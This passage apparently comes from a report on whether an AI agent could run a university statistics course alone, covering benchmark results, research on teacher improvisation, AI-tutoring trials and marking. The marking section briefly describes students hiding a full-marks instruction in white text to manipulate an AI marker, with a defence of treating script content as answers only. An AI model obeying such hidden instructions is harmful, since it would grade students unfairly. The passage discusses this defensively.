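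In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without the adapter. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

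The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score seems more relevant to the professor scenario, because an agent taking over a course could use any memory feature its provider sells to everyone. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid human players about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses.

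A near-perfect score is strong evidence that AI models can learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience, but weaker evidence that they can take over a course. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also don't advance until the player moves, and some have an undo button. An agent that emails 40 students the wrong exam date cannot undo the mistake, and some students will not read the correction.

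### Can notes replace learning?

Astra's result also matters for an older dispute about continual learning, which means learning from experience after training ends. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use the model. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a model with fixed weights cannot learn a job the way a person does.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from the same year first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", makes a similar argument using AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the computer game StarCraft II. AlphaStar practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay's deliberately absurd estimate for human professionals, who are assumed to play 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, comes to only 23 years of playing time. The essay concludes that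 humans learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

Some top players also suspected that opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly had learned to beat it, while it kept playing the same way. The essay therefore predicts that the AI would be favoured in a best-of-five match on one day and the human in a best-of-100 match over a month. A 15-week course is more like the long match. Students might notice by week 4 that the agent accepts any excuse involving a broken laptop. If the agent never noticed the pattern, they could soon get an extension whenever they wanted one.

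The usual reply is that a model can read about its earlier experience instead of storing it in its weights. Its context, the text it can consider at once, is now long enough to hold much of a course. Three hours of class a week for 15 weeks, at 9,000 spoken words an hour, comes to about 400,000 words, or roughly 540,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Even if the transcript fits in the context, the model may not use it well. ASCII's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か*, a Japanese news report, gives Google's own results on GraphWalks, a test of working with long inputs. On inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%. No independent group had checked these figures. Even the best score leaves room for many mistakes, so an agent should also keep short, organised notes.

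Carlsmith's work with Claude produced a useful example of such notes, a 665-line file that describes how to build and check the quizzes, including how to catch the zero-point error in Canvas. Claude can read the file in a new session and avoid the error without any change to its weights. For a procedure like this, the difference between reading notes and learning seems to matter little in practice.

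Evidence from 2026 has weakened some of the essay's broader claims. Its author wrote that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, but OpenAI now says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Astra also learned new games in fewer actions than most people needed, without any change to its weights. The critics can still answer that Astra's original training used far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and that the games take people minutes while a course takes months.

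The dispute probably matters little during the first weekend, because the human substitute would also be working from files and notes. It matters more once teaching begins. The agent can write down that half the class confuses the standard deviation with the standard error, but it would find it harder to write down how to tell whether a quiet class is thinking or lost, which a human teacher learns from weeks with the same people. If the agent misreads a silence in week 2 and records that the students understood, it may still rely on that mistaken note in week 5.

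## Improvising in front of a class

The agent has to respond to 40 students during class. Research on teachers suggests that people improvise well largely because they have prepared for years rather than a weekend. An AI model probably learned much of the same material in training. There is less evidence about whether it can tell, during class, when it needs to use that material.

### Scripts and routines

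In *Creative teaching* (2004), Keith Sawyer, a psychologist who studies creativity, calls teaching "disciplined improvisation". People had long compared teaching to a performance to emphasise teachers' creativity, but the comparison had become associated with reforms that gave teachers a script. Sawyer keeps the comparison but makes the performance improvised, with teacher and students working out the lesson together.

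In an earlier mailing-list discussion, Sawyer (2002) agreed that his ideas fit discussion classes better than lectures. The agent could perhaps get through much of a lecture with a script, but not through the questions afterwards.

In 1989, Hilda Borko and Carol Livingston compared how novice and expert mathematics teachers planned, taught and looked back on their lessons. According to *Synthesis of Research on Teachers' Reflective Thinking* (Sparks-Langer and Colton, 1991), the novices got into trouble when they tried to respond to students. Once they left their scripted lessons, they could not return to them and had to make a new plan while more than 20 students waited. The experts improvised easily from sketchy plans.

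In *Understanding Expertise in Teaching*, Tsui reviews studies of novice and expert teachers and quotes one novice who said she had to think out her questions and their answers ahead of time because "I can't ad-lib it too well". Some novices wrote down what they would put on the blackboard, while experts' notes could be as short as a shopping list.

The experts' plans were short because the rest was in their heads. They remembered how the lesson had gone before, and they had a stock of routines, which are well-practised ways of running an activity or dealing with a common difficulty. Routines take little conscious attention, which leaves more for whatever is new. An agent that copied only the short notes would miss most of the preparation.

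Teachers also need time to acquire routines. Sparks-Langer and Colton describe a study by Sandra Hollingsworth that followed 10 teachers through a training programme and into teaching. Hollingsworth had hoped the programme would shift their attention from running activities to what students were learning, but she found little change until their second or third year on the job. She believed everyday classroom management had become automatic by then.

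Studies in this field are often small. *Math Lessons*, another comparison of novices and experts, covers two novice and four expert elementary teachers. Experts also know more than novices about students, and often about the subject, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of their routines. Still, the experts probably could not have taught from such brief notes without those routines.

In a study from Tsui's review that closely resembles the professor scenario, Kathy Carter and colleagues asked teachers to take over a new class. The experts were more concerned with finding out what the students knew, for their own use, while the novices focused on reviewing the material for the students' benefit. An agent that sets an ungraded quiz in the first week does what the experts did, as long as the results change what it teaches next.

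### Knowing how students go wrong

Answering a confused student takes more than knowledge of statistics. *Those Who Understand* (Shulman, 1986) introduced the term "pedagogical content knowledge" for what else teachers need to know about their subject. It includes the most useful examples, analogies and explanations for each topic, what makes the topic easy or hard, and the misconceptions that students bring to it. Because no single explanation works best for everyone, a teacher needs several.

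Shulman thought that tests for teachers had missed this kind of knowledge. A California exam from 1875 gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching, while the state standards of the 1980s left out the subject being taught. He wanted an exam with questions such as how preadolescents are most likely to misunderstand photosynthesis and how to correct them, which a biology graduate might be unable to answer.

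Shulman followed new secondary-school teachers for at least a year to learn how a successful student becomes someone who can explain the subject to others. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics, reported earlier, are evidence that it can do mathematics but not that it can explain it to students.

Even so, short notice is probably less of a handicap for an AI model here than in any other part of improvisation. Textbooks and teaching guides discuss the common misconceptions in introductory statistics at length. Over the weekend, the agent could list the common errors for each topic, with a question that would reveal each error and three ways of explaining the point. The human substitute might think of fewer errors but have a better idea of which ones her department's students make.

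### What a plan is for

The agent's list is useful only if the agent can decide when to depart from the lesson plan. In the 1980s, AI researchers argued about what plans do, and two of their theories lead to different expectations of the agent.

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) call the older theory of plans "plan-as-program". A planner works out a sequence of actions, and a much simpler executive carries them out. If something goes wrong, the executive stops and hands control back to the planner. In their alternative, "plan-as-communication", a plan is more like a set of directions from another person. Whoever uses it has to interpret it, and treats it as one resource among others in "continually redeciding what to do".

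Suchman (1985) reached a similar view from anthropology in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers had assumed that people's actions follow from their plans. Suchman argues that plans are necessarily vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which people will use them. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain.

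Suchman opens by contrasting two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and whatever else he notices. He can point to the destination at any time but cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks all action is like the second navigator's, even when the person has a plan.

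Agre and Chapman tested a plan of this kind on three people who did not know the area. Each person got brief directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions left out a detour around a fence and a parking lot, and named a street that had no sign near the relevant corner. All three found the station.

Last year's slides are directions of this kind, except that the professor probably wrote them for himself. A slide that says only "heights example" may stand for ten minutes of discussion. The agent has to guess what the discussion was for and then judge whether this class needs it.

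Agre and Chapman argue that branches added to a script to avoid the need for judgement help only with events someone anticipated, and that opportunities are even harder to anticipate than obstacles. A wrong answer that exposes a widespread confusion is an opportunity, but a script might treat it only as a delay. They also object to replanning only after a failure, which they compare to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. An agent that reconsidered its teaching only after a bad midterm would make a similar mistake.

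A script covering every situation would also be very long. Matthew Ginsberg raised this objection to "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in any situation. He extended it to a program by Agre and Chapman, which led Chapman to publish a reply. In the statistics course, each of the 40 students may or may not be following the current topic, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. A teacher manages because most of these combinations call for one of a few responses, such as explaining again, asking a question or moving on.

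Pengi, the program that Ginsberg criticised, played a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. It improvised without a plan, choosing each action from what was on the screen at that moment. Agre and Chapman say it played a "pretty decent game" but regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet prepared it for. They also accept that many other activities need plans. A university course is surely one of them, since students have to know the exam date in advance.

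Modern language models can read a vague plan in ordinary English and suggest a sensible interpretation, which the plan-executing programs of the 1980s could not do. This greatly weakens the old complaint that computers can only follow plans mechanically. But the people in Boston could also see the streets, and the agent's interpretation will be only as good as its information about the class.

### From noticing to returning to the plan

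Lampert and Graziani (2009) cite a review of studies in which expert mathematics teachers quickly diagnose what students understand, compare it with how the discipline understands the topic, and then "fashion a response". This becomes a loop if the teacher also notices something before diagnosing it, and acts and returns to the plan after choosing a response.

Jazby (2018), in *Improvising in the Primary Mathematics Classroom*, happened to record a whole loop of this kind. Three teachers in a larger study wore head-mounted cameras while teaching a lesson they had planned, and soon afterwards watched the video and described what they had thought and noticed. One of them, Hannah, gave her class of five- and six-year-olds in Melbourne collections of 30 to 40 ice-lolly sticks. The lesson was about grouping, so she expected them to make bundles of ten.

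Hannah noticed that many of the children were counting the sticks one by one. They counted quickly and accurately, so an observer who checked only their answers would have thought the lesson was going well. Hannah concluded that the task gave the children no reason to make bundles, since bundling took longer than counting.

At first she did not know how to respond. She doubted that drawing would help the children, but she asked them to draw the method they had used because she hoped to learn something from the pictures. Then she overheard two boys talking about bundling, stopped the class and had the boys explain why they had changed their minds. Her goal of teaching children to group in tens did not change, which gave her something to return to when the planned activity failed.

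In an episode of about 15 minutes, Jazby found 17 moments at which Hannah recalled noticing something and linked it to what she could or could not do next. He concludes that theories of improvisation should pay more attention to how teachers move, look and change the classroom, and less to calculations in their heads. He studied one teacher in one lesson, and she may have reasoned in ways she could not recall. The result still counts against testing improvisation with a written exam, because Hannah spent much of the time looking for information that an exam question would have supplied.

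An online agent cannot walk between desks, but it can set a short task, much as a teacher might ask for drawings, and see from the answers how the students are thinking.

### A question with 20 minutes left

Suppose the statistics class covered sampling distributions last week and is now learning about hypothesis tests. With 20 minutes left, a student asks whether a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance the null hypothesis is true.

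The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually the claim that there is no effect, is true. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, it cannot by itself give the probability that it is.

A scripted system with no branch for the question would go to the next slide. A better script would include a correction for this misconception, since it is so common, and sometimes that would be enough. But the script would give the same correction whether one student was confused or 20 were.

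A question-answering system would reply to the student who asked, and its answer might well be clearer than the professor's. It might then ask whether that made sense, the student might say yes, and the class would continue. The system would have answered correctly without learning anything about the other 39 students.

A good teacher would suspect that other students were confused too. She could put four interpretations of the p-value on the screen and ask everyone to choose one before she answered. Suppose 20 of the 40 students choose a wrong one. She asks a few of them what last week's graph of a sampling distribution showed, and they say the individual measurements in one sample. It actually showed the results that researchers would get if they repeated the whole study many times. Students who missed this cannot understand "a result at least as extreme", so repeating the definition of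 a p-value would not help them much.

The teacher therefore drops the remaining slides and asks every student to toss a coin ten times. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the class will treat a large number of heads as evidence against it. The probability of at least eight heads from a fair coin is:

> (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.055

The three numbers in brackets count the ways of getting eight, nine and ten heads, out of 1,024 equally likely sequences. In a class of 40, about two students should get eight or more heads. A student with exactly eight has a p-value of 0.055. The mistaken interpretation would give her coin only a 5.5% chance of being fair, but it is an ordinary coin, like everyone else's. A graph of all 40 results also gives the class a rough sampling distribution, the topic they had misunderstood.

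The exercise could also go wrong, because there is about a one in ten chance that nobody gets eight heads. The teacher can then ask everyone to toss again. A teacher who has used the exercise before will know this, but one who invented it on the spot may be embarrassed.

The time might go as follows:

- Two minutes for the first poll.
- Three minutes to find out what the students misunderstood.
- Seven minutes to toss the coins and plot the results.
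- Five minutes to discuss them.
- Three minutes for a second poll with a different p-value, to check whether the exercise worked.

The teacher then has to return to the plan. The coin exercise has just used one-sided tests, so if the skipped slides introduced them, she can shorten that part on Wednesday. If she also moves next week's assignment, her improvisation has led to adaptation. If the first poll had shown that only three students were confused, she should probably have answered briefly, carried on with the slides and written to those three afterwards.

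The human substitute might not manage all this. Lampert and Graziani say that even most experienced teachers can count as novices at teaching that responds so closely to students, and some researchers they cite question whether novices should be expected to improvise like this. The substitute may be an excellent statistician who says "Good question, let's come back to that on Wednesday". The agent only has to do as well as she does, not as well as the good teacher in the example.

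### What AI systems can do live

Some academics doubt that AI can improvise. In *AI turns the classroom from structured event into improv class*, Hovy (2026) lists improvisation, intuition, empathy, openness and trust among the human skills that AI "cannot model or perform". Hovy, who works on computing at Bocconi University, describes giving up control of his lesson plans, which he found stressful at first and then rewarding. He doesn't test an AI system, so the article is better evidence about what good classes are like than about what AI can't do.

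Researchers often test AI tutors with written dialogues. The system typically reads a conversation in which a student has made a mistake, and graders score its next message. They may check whether it identifies the mistake and helps the student find the answer without giving it away. To answer the p-value question well, the system would need to recognise that the student had reversed a conditional probability, and it might ask what the calculation assumes.

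Such a test is relevant to diagnosing a problem and choosing a response, but less relevant to noticing one, because the conversation has already been picked out as containing a mistake. It also leaves out the limited class time and the other 39 students. For example, withholding the answer is usually good tutoring, but with two minutes left it may be better to give the class the answer and return to the reasons next time.

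In live speech, people also have to know when to talk. Suchman describes rules that the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson found in ordinary conversation. At each point where a speaker might be finishing, the speaker can choose who talks next. If the speaker doesn't, someone else can start, and if nobody does, the speaker can continue. People apply these rules without thinking and use the listener's behaviour to judge how the conversation is going.

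When a class is silent after a question, the students may be thinking, lost or waiting for someone else to answer. A voice system that treats every pause as its turn to speak would work tolerably with one caller, but in the statistics course it would keep answering its own questions, and the students would soon stop trying to answer. It would need to wait longer or ask a student by name.

Schegloff, whom Suchman quotes, points out that lecturers also respond to students' faces. They may explain a point again if they see wrinkled brows, or move on to a subtler one after a few nods. The agent could see these reactions over video, but only from students who leave their cameras on. The human substitute would have the same difficulty when teaching online.

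GPT-5's low scores for working memory and speed, given earlier, suggest that live interaction was a weakness in 2025. But those scores are too old to show what current voice and video models can do, and they come from tests of individual abilities rather than from teaching a group. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are newer and much stronger, but the games are turn-based, so they don't test whether a model can respond in real time.

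No published trial appears to have put an AI system in charge of a live class of about 40 students and scored how it handled unexpected questions. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect the agent to be better at explaining than at judging when the class needs an explanation.

The agent's one clear advantage online would be how fast it reads. Instead of running a poll, it could ask all 40 students to type a sentence saying what a p-value means. A human who spent 15 seconds on each sentence would need ten minutes to read them, half of the time left in the class. An AI model could sort them by type of error in seconds, and might find a third misunderstanding that was not among the poll's options. This could make up for much of what it misses in students' faces and silences. The agent could also hold 40 separate text conversations at once, but the students would then learn nothing from each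 other, and it would no longer be leading a discussion.

The students' impressions would be weak evidence of how well the agent improvised. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone in another room who they believed was a counsellor. The answers were random, but the students still found sensible advice in them. When two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more or had a deeper reason. Students in the statistics course might interpret a fluent agent's answers just as generously. A better check would be to raise the same p-value question in two classes, one with three confused students and one with 20, and see whether the agent taught the rest of the hour differently.

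## Whether students learn, and whether their work is marked fairly

A test taken without AI measures teaching better than students' impressions do. Researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), which lets them compare exams with different scales. If the SD of an exam is 15 marks, a gain of 0.3 SD is 4.5 marks, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a review of 747 randomized trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

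### Lessons of an hour or two

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor on 194 students in Kestin's introductory physics course at Harvard. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), one group attended class while the other did a parallel lesson with the tutor at home, and the groups swapped the following week. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback, so they were a stronger comparison than plain lectures would have been. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They gained about twice as much with the tutor, which implies that they averaged about 2.8 beforehand.

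Humans had done most of the preparation. Kestin and his colleagues chose the activities and wrote the tutor's instructions for each lesson. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* adds that they gave the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback notes Kestin planned to use in class, and that a proctor watched the home sessions over Zoom. The trial is good evidence that AI can deliver an expert's lesson, but in the standard case the agent would also have to write the lesson.

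*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) left more of this work to the AI. The researchers, from the company Handshake AI, studied 2,383 people preparing for questions like those on the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. Each student spent an hour either with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with a human expert, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors were general-purpose models given two prompts with little guidance. They saw the student's mistakes on a first test, decided what to teach, and wrote the practice problems and answer keys. Former GRE question writers wrote the tests.

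Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and 0.58 points less than those with human tutors. The 90% confidence interval for the second difference ran from −2.18 to 1.03 points. The researchers had decided to treat a difference within 4.09 points as equivalent, so the AI tutors counted as equivalent to human tutors overall, although the result for verbal questions alone was inconclusive.

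This trial comes closer to a short-notice takeover, since nobody prepared the tutors for a particular student. But the GRE is a familiar exam with a fixed goal. The researchers also discarded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs, and a lecturer has to teach those students too.

### Help that replaces practice

An AI tutor can also improve students' work without improving what they can do alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey either one of two tutors based on GPT-4 or no AI. One tutor resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had prompts designed to protect learning. PsyPost reports that the trial covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes.

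During practice, the ChatGPT-like tutor raised grades by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ChatGPT-like tutor did 17% worse than those who had never had a tutor, apparently because they had used it as a crutch. The guarded tutor prevented most of this harm, but *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) points out that it did not produce a clear gain over no AI. An agent that judged its teaching by homework marks would have rated both tutors as highly successful.

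*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in a university course on mathematical proof. The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get early access to an AI support system and 78 to wait. Early access improved homework, but everyone took the next midterm without AI, and there the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52. That difference was not statistically significant.

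Restricting access to an AI tutor can lower students' scores. Fischer, Rau and Rilke studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD compared with a textbook alone, and students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read on their own first. Asking about a difficult text may be less likely to replace thinking than asking for the solution to a problem. The agent would need to determine which of these its students were doing.

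Some human tutors decide when to stop asking questions and let a student move on. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, tested this kind of tutoring on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools over seven weeks. Some pupils got written hints when they made a mistake. The others chatted with a tutor, and for each session the platform randomly assigned them either a human or LearnLM, a model Google had tuned for teaching.

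After a LearnLM session, pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 95% credible interval for the difference between LearnLM and the human tutors ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM may have had no advantage.

In this trial, human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts while changing at most a character or two, and a later review found only five factual errors. Of their edits, 44.3% concerned pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. The platform also gave the model the misconception behind each wrong answer. The trial therefore can't show how well pupils would have done if the tutors hadn't edited the messages, or if the model had needed to diagnose the mistakes itself.

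### From a lesson to a term

A gain after one or two lessons may not last for 15 weeks. A new tool can be interesting because it is new. Students in an experiment usually turn up, but students in a course can skip class and open the tutor only when an assignment is due. They also have to remember in week 15 what they learned in week 3.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gives some idea of how much students forget. Right after a session, AI access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD). A week later the advantage was 3.9 points (0.21 SD, p = 0.068). The estimates were too imprecise to establish that the advantage had shrunk or to rule out that it had disappeared.

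Oreopoulos and colleagues also tested students after a week. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised mathematics for one class period on a platform with or without an AI tutor. The most encouraging result came from students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Those with the AI tutor later scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the first type of exercise they had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant. The tutor did help students recover from mistakes in fewer attempts. The researchers built the lessons, and teachers still ran the classes.

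Motivation may be a bigger problem than forgetting. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI literacy platform for elementary-school pupils. Nearly half of the pupils who were left to use the platform on their own never did, despite having time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. University students have grades to worry about, but in the proof course 16 of the 75 students with early access sent the system no messages or requests for feedback.

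Students who drop out also make results harder to interpret. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science, the tutor raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations compared with ordinary revision. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second, and the control group lost more of its members. If weaker pupils were more likely to leave one group than the other, that difference could explain some of the measured gain.

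*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant variation in effects with the length of the intervention. This is some evidence against a large novelty effect, but long trials have been rare. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of the 44 studies they examined from an earlier meta-analysis had lasted eight weeks or less.

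Their own trial lasted five months and included 770 students learning Python at ten high schools in Taipei. Everyone had the same AI tutor. For half the students, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each practice problem, based on their earlier attempts and conversations with the tutor. These students scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI than those who got the problems in a fixed order. The paper says this gain may equal six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

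The Taipei result is good evidence that software can adapt practice to individual students over a long course. The adaptation was narrow, because the algorithm chose among four difficulty levels and could not drop a topic or rewrite a lecture. Professors had developed the lessons, teaching assistants edited the AI-written problems, and external graders marked the exam.

A longer trial found smaller effects. *One Click Away* reports on two years of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Assigning students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The estimate for a student who took part actively all year was 0.14 SD.

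*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to a university course. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, in subjects including statistics and probability. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce AI immediately or wait a term, then compared how much each class's results had changed from previous years.

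AI raised scores on proctored exams by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers detected no change in engagement or course evaluations. They excluded ten classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use, which was sensible, but they had not preregistered this rule.

The instructors still did the professor's whole job. They had all taught the course before, and they designed the AI tools themselves, including practice tutors, simulations and role-play exercises. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the instructors' knowledge of their students. That is plausible, but the trial compared instructor-designed AI with no new AI, so it can't show that a standard tool would have done worse.

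One instructor never released the planned AI agents because their answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. An agent with only a weekend to prepare might also run out of time before its answers were accurate enough, and there would be no professor to teach the class without it.

None of these trials removed the teacher for a term and compared the result with a human substitute. An AI tutor that adds 0.3 SD to a professor's course might add less to a course without a professor, or it might add more because students need it more. The human substitute could also give students an AI tutor. If the testers allowed this, the agent would have to do as well as the substitute and the tutor together.

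### Agreement between markers

Marking can go wrong even if the students learn a lot. Researchers often judge an AI marker by how closely it agrees with a human, but the percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose a lecturer accepts 32 of 40 answers to a question about p-values. A program that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with her 80% of the time.

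Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If an AI marker also accepts 32 answers and agrees with the lecturer on 34 of the 40, the observed agreement is 0.85. The chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, so kappa is 0.17 ÷ 0.32, about 0.53. The program that accepted everything would have a kappa of zero.

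Whether 0.53 is good depends on how well two lecturers agree. If a colleague marking the same answers also reached about 0.53, the AI would be about as close to the lecturer as another human, but if the colleague reached 0.9, the AI would be much worse. Lecturers probably agree more on a calculation with one correct result than on an essay or a proof with a gap in it, so a single figure for "AI marking" means little.

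Even good agreement with human markers doesn't guarantee fair grades. An AI might put all 40 students in the right order but give each of them five marks too few, which would matter to anyone near a grade boundary. It might also share a human marker's mistakes, such as rewarding answers for being long.

Consistency is easier to check, because the agent can mark the same script twice, or mark the pile in a different order. Random errors partly cancel out over a term. If each mark is off by about five marks, the average of eight equally weighted assignments will be off by only about 5 ÷ √8, or 1.8. Bias does not cancel out, so if the agent takes three marks off every correct answer in clumsy English, a student who writes that way will finish the course three marks lower. Testers could look for this bias by rewriting some answers in more polished English, leaving the statistics unchanged, and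 seeing whether the marks rise.

Students may also try to trick the marking model into giving them higher marks. A student might hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page. The agent could defend against this by removing the formatting and treating everything in a script as an answer, never as an instruction. A subtler method, which also works on tired human markers, is to repeat phrases from the marking guide without applying them to the data.

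Instructors' own reports of AI marking are encouraging but limited. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post about a theory of computation course at Illinois Tech, the professor marked the midterms himself, then asked an AI to mark a few, and its scores were similar to his. He did not say how many scripts it marked or how large the differences were, and no second human marked them.

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, used AI marking throughout a ten-week course with 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell, but the AI's scores did not count toward grades. Claude gave each in-class exercise a score out of five and written feedback, while students got credit just for submitting it. His students had endorsed a right to appeal any AI grade to a human without penalty, though the AI-written assignment that asked them to list rights had given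 this one as an example.

The agent in the standard case has to award real grades. If students can appeal to the head of department, every successful appeal is an intervention, since a human has corrected the agent's work. A successful appeal should not automatically fail the agent, because students appeal against human markers too. The testers could compare how many of the agent's marks the head changed with how many of the substitute's.

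Errors in the answer key would be more serious than errors on individual scripts, since they could affect the whole class. In StudentBench, students disputed about 11% of the answers to practice problems they had attempted with GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate for any of the AI tutors. Some of the students were presumably wrong, but an agent should still solve its own exam again before using it. Pisan's students also endorsed a rule that he must personally solve any AI-written problem before assigning it. When he checked the three outside sources cited in his AI-generated class materials, none supported the text as cited.

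### Homework that AI can do

Even perfect marking would be of little use if students submitted work done by another AI. Last year's assignments may therefore no longer measure what students know, and the agent has to decide what to do about this before it announces the grade weights.

In *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, Kästner (2026) describes changing his Carnegie Mellon course on building software around machine learning, which usually has 100 to 170 students. Around 2021, a colleague suggested trying GPT-3 on his reading quizzes, and it passed without seeing the assigned papers. He changed nothing at the time. By 2026, AI agents could do all his assignments, and he had redesigned most of the assessment while barely changing what he wanted students to learn.

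He now lets students use AI for everything except exams. After each assignment, they meet a teaching assistant for 15 minutes to answer questions about it, instead of writing reflections on their work. The meeting is worth 20% of the assignment's points and is graded pass or fail. Students who fail can try again without penalty, so a strict assistant takes more of their time but doesn't lower their marks.

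Research on teaching favours frequent, low-stakes assignments over a few big exams, but AI makes the small assignments easy to fake, and Kästner acknowledges making compromises as a result. He used to let students resubmit some work to regain lost points, but he came to suspect them of handing in AI-generated solutions and reading only the criticism, so resubmissions now carry a 10% penalty. He still keeps some work that students can fake, because it helps those who want to learn.

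Other instructors assess students differently. The Illinois Tech professor gives credit for completing homework, whether or not it is correct, and relies on proctored exams. Pisan replaced exams with in-class exercises, weekly projects and a team project. When his students designed their own assessment policies for such a course, most groups brought exams back. *What's Old Is New* (2026) compares two versions of a ten-week probability course with the same lectures and exams. One graded the weekly homework, and the other graded students on small-group tutorials instead, which the paper credits with improved learning.

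Kästner's account is public, so copying one of these designs would mainly test the agent's knowledge. The agent would also need judgement to choose among them for this course. For example, 15-minute conversations with 40 students would take ten hours, the human substitute's entire assumed workload for a week, so she would have time for them perhaps twice in the term. An agent that can hold many conversations at once could have them after every assignment, which might be one of its largest advantages over her.

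The agent is at a disadvantage because the course is online. A student on a video call could read out answers from another AI, whereas Kästner's students meet an assistant in person. Exams have the same problem. Li and colleagues counted an exam as AI-proof only if students took it in person, under supervision. The agent would probably have to ask the university for a room and invigilators. This should not count as an intervention, because a human lecturer teaching online would need them too.

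The agent may also have to revise its design during the term. Suppose the class averages 92% on the first three assignments and 55% on the midterm. The exam may have been too hard, or students may have used AI on the homework and learned less than their scores suggested. The agent could ask ten students to explain their homework solutions. If most can't, it should stop relying on homework to decide what to teach next. Changing the grade weights in week 8 would bring complaints, so the agent could keep them and add a short conversation to each remaining assignment.

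## Courses already handed in large part to AI

Several universities already let AI do much of the teaching in courses that count towards a degree. In the best-documented cases, people planned the course in advance and stayed to answer questions and decide grades. Each of these courses tests part of the standard case with real students, but none tests all of it.

### A cloud computing course in Bangalore

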